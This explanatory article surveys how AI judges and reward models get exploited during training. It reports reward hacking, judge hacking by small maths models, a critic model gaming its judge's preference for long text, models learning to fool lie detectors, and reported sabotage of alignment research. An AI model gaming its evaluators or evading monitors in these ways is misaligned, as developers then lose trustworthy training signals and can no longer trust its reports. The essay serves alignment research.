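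The modest view has gained supporters. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. One of his reasons is that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The record on jailbreaks fits Garriga-Alonso's reasoning, since developers have failed repeatedly without causing a catastrophe and the best defences have improved.

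But that process depends on people noticing each failure and surviving it. A developer can usually recognise a jailbroken answer once someone reports it, but if a system is so capable that its developer can't tell a good answer from a harmful one, there may be no report to learn from. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman. Marks said he was very optimistic about systems not much smarter than people, and worried most about systems much smarter than the smartest humans, which would be hard to monitor.

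## Do methods for aligning AI depend on robust models?

Many alignment methods depend on robust models, because developers often use one AI model to train or check another. If the checking model has a flaw, the model in training can learn to exploit it without anyone writing a jailbreak. Researchers disagree about how robust the checking model has to be. A checking model that misjudges some answers does little harm if the model in training never gives those answers, or if people correct the checking model soon after those answers appear.

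### Main systems and helpers

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that models' lack of robustness is a concern for alignment. The essay distinguishes main systems, which act in the world, from helpers, which developers use to train or check them. A typical helper is a reward model, a network that learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer. It can score far more answers than people could read, and reinforcement learning then makes the main system more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. Researchers call it reward hacking when the main system gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

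FAR.AI worries more about flaws in helpers than in main systems. Someone who fools a well-aligned main system may cause harm on that occasion, but a main system that fools its helper during training may end up misaligned for everyone. The essay rates five approaches by how able the main system is to exploit the helper and how much incentive it has to do so:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
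| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they can't easily check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplification, in which copies of an imitation-trained model work together and a new model learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
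| Auditing tools that look for problems after training | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are FAR.AI's judgement, not measurements. Imitation rates well because training rewards the main system only for matching the examples, but imitation can't make a system much more capable than humans. Auditing tools don't give the system a score to optimize. But if a developer keeps adjusting the training until a tool stops detecting problems, the resulting system may still have problems that the tool can't detect.

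A model in training also has advantages that someone attacking a commercial chatbot lacks. Every attempt gets a score, nobody bans the model for failing, and even a small experiment can include tens of thousands of attempts. But the developer can stop the training, repair the judge or discard the model.

### How optimisation finds a judge's mistakes

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer relies too heavily on a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for people, and its scores counted as the truth. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then used those models to improve a language model's answers. The large reward model's scores for the answers rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.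 This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The simplest method they studied is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and software picks the one with the highest score. The true score of the chosen answer follows

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes undo the benefit. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

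| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

By this formula, choosing from 147 answers works best here, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. The 24 million figure is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues tested only up to 60,000 answers. But they had chosen the formula using data up to 1,000, so the larger test checked its predictions on new data.

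The decline probably comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A language model with 6 billion weights exploited the reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring. But Gao and colleagues warn that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate a judge deliberately, and that the formula may fail for a model that is.

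### Language models as judges

Developers now often use an ordinary language model as the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems using judges that didn't see the correct answers. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion weights, before and after 150 training steps:

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
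| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion weights | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion weights | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion weights | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The largest of these judges still accepted a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. But when Wang rewarded the small model for correct answers instead, its accuracy didn't detectably improve either. So the judges caused the falls in accuracy, but not the lack of improvement under the largest one.

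A flaw in a judge matters only if the model in training comes across it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which flaw a model would exploit first by calculating

exposure = answers per step × share that use the trick × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the model uses it in 0.1% of answers. With 256 answers per step, the trick earns a reward about 0.23 times per step. A second trick, which the judge accepts 60% of the time and the model uses in 2% of answers, earns a reward about 3.1 times per step. Training will probably reinforce the second trick first, even though the judge is more likely to reject it.

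In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited its judge, it started with the trick that had the highest exposure. But Lyu and colleagues had to teach the models the tricks first. Before this teaching, the original model used any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and models that hadn't learned the tricks didn't exploit the judge at all in 300 training steps. As with jailbreaks, a weakness can exist without being easy to find. A more capable model might find one sooner by reasoning about how the judge works, but the researchers couldn't test this with such small models.

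In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied training in which a weaker model judges a stronger one, the situation developers will face if they use current models to train future ones. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder maths problems, with the less capable Flash Lite as judge. The model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell while the judge's scores rose.

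They then tried debate, in which a second copy of the model criticises each solution before the judge decides. The critic gets less reward the more the judge's votes favour the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the model trained on the correct answers. The model also learned more slowly with debate, which may explain part of why it took longer to exploit the judge, but doesn't explain the higher peak.

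Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. The critic was meant to protect the judge, but without the limit it exploited the judge's preference for long criticism by writing more and more, and it won almost every time.

Developers can also make judges more robust directly. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that adversarial training made reward models harder to exploit without making them less effective. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) made a reward model more robust by retraining it on a small number of its own failures, but doesn't claim that the retrained model would withstand every change of wording.

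### Can regular human feedback correct the judge?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to FAR.AI that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't need an adversarially robust reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives. If the main system starts to exploit a flaw, bad answers will appear among those that people rate, and their ratings will correct the reward model. On this view, a less robust reward model mainly means the developer has to collect more ratings. Greenblatt acknowledged that people have to recognise the bad answers for this to work.

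The mathematics gives him some support. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows d × (α − β × ln d). If the developer retrains the reward model k times, so that each round covers a distance of only d/k, the total becomes

true score = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the best score from a single round is about 1.36, and four rounds can reach about 5.4 if α and β stay the same in every round. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

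Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of feedback on small models. The reward models became more robust with each round, especially when they learned from the ratings of all earlier rounds. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. These results mostly support Greenblatt, though the formula was too optimistic in predicting that each round would help equally. The experiment used a larger reward model in place of people, so it didn't test what happens when the main system learns to fool its human raters. In an older experiment that FAR.AI cites, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object when it wasn't.

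FAR.AI accepted that feedback during training makes the method more tolerant of flaws, but doubted people could always keep up. A reward model might generalise well from a few corrections, or people might have to correct almost every exploit separately. FAR.AI was most concerned about training a system to do things no human can do, which would take far more reinforcement learning than bringing out skills the model already has. The system might exploit the reward model before people had rated enough answers.

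Greenblatt also pointed to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that such methods also make answers worse if training goes too far, and that the decline follows nearly the same formula as with a separate reward model.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous reward hacking is. Greenblatt expected it mainly to make a product less useful, giving companies a strong reason to fix it early. FAR.AI feared that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly could create a harmful tendency, and that later training might only teach the model to hide it.

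Later experiments make reward hacking look less benign. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues that it can lead to wider misalignment. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, described controlled experiments in which models trained in real coding environments learned to sabotage alignment research. These experiments show that misalignment can spread this way, but they don't measure how often it does in normal development. Reward hacking may become more common as companies use more reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models and found substantially more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

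Greenblatt's argument applies best to tasks that people can check and to training that pauses often enough for them to do so. It applies much less to systems whose mistakes even experts can't see. Scalable oversight is meant for such systems, but it relies on help from AI models that may have flaws of their own.

### Methods that tolerate faults

FAR.AI was more hopeful about designing alignment methods that still work when a helper fails than about making every helper robust. It compared this to limiting a program's permissions on a computer, so that a flaw in the program can do only limited damage. The essay suggests several ways to do it:

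- Keep auditing tools separate from training, so that the main system gets no practice at fooling them.
- Use several very different kinds of checks, so that one is likely to raise an alarm if the others fail.
- Start from a model that imitates people and limit how far further training can move it.
- Return the main system to an earlier version from time to time and continue with the improved judge, which then only has to avoid falling for the same trick twice.

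Wolf and colleagues tested something close to the last idea by restarting each round from the original model. This reliably limited overoptimisation, but also how much the model could improve. Models that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so correcting the judge may not be enough to correct the model.

Limiting how far training can change a model has a similar drawback. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. It prevented some damage but didn't produce better answers for the same amount of change.

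FAR.AI's work on lie detectors, which are meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity, shows why some checks should stay out of training. In a September 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, Gleave said that training a model against a lie detector could make it much more honest, but that under some training methods the model learned to fool the detector instead. He recommended keeping a separate, more rigorous test that is not used in training. Without one, a developer could see that a model passes the detector and wrongly conclude that it has become more honest.

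All of these measures still require something trustworthy. Somebody has to notice that a helper has failed, and different checks can still share a weakness. With fault tolerance, only a few small components have to be secure, which should be easier to achieve than securing every model involved.

### When a vulnerable main system helps

Being able to fool the main system also has an advantage. Another reader of the essay pointed out that developers could use adversarial inputs to test a system they suspected of deceiving them. For example, if the system had secretly broken into a server, a jailbreak might get it to reveal this. A perfectly robust system could resist such tests, so solving robustness might help AI systems keep secrets from their developers.

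FAR.AI agreed that this could be useful, especially as an early warning, but thought the opportunity might not last long, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might soon learn to make itself robust. Criminals and hostile AI systems could also exploit the same weakness unless the developer kept the model isolated.

A developer can protect the public from misuse and still keep this opportunity. It can switch off its classifiers and account monitoring internally and test the underlying model, which may be much easier to fool than the product it sells.

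### Robustness before, after or never

FAR.AI's essay counts robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. That is a low bar, because attackers could still trick a system into somewhat bad trades. The essay gives subjective probabilities for when AI will clear it, relative to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did:

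| When robustness is solved | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

FAR.AI therefore thought there was an 80% chance that developers would have to align the first transformative systems using helpers that those systems could exploit. A later solution might come from much more funding and from AI researchers themselves working on the problem. The essay compares this to cryptography, where people broke one cipher after another for centuries. A US standard from 1975 was broken in 1999, but its successor had withstood more than twenty years of attacks by the time FAR.AI wrote the essay.

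If robustness is never solved, a hostile government or another AI could trick even a well-meaning AI system into doing harm. The essay suggests that deterrence, agreements between AI systems or a single dominant system might then keep the peace, but deterrence could fail and a dominant system would concentrate power.

The reasoning behind Gleave's more recent optimism doesn't apply to a judge used in training. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders now have the advantage in stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful projects, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing. A model in training, however, can benefit from a single answer that the judge scores too highly.
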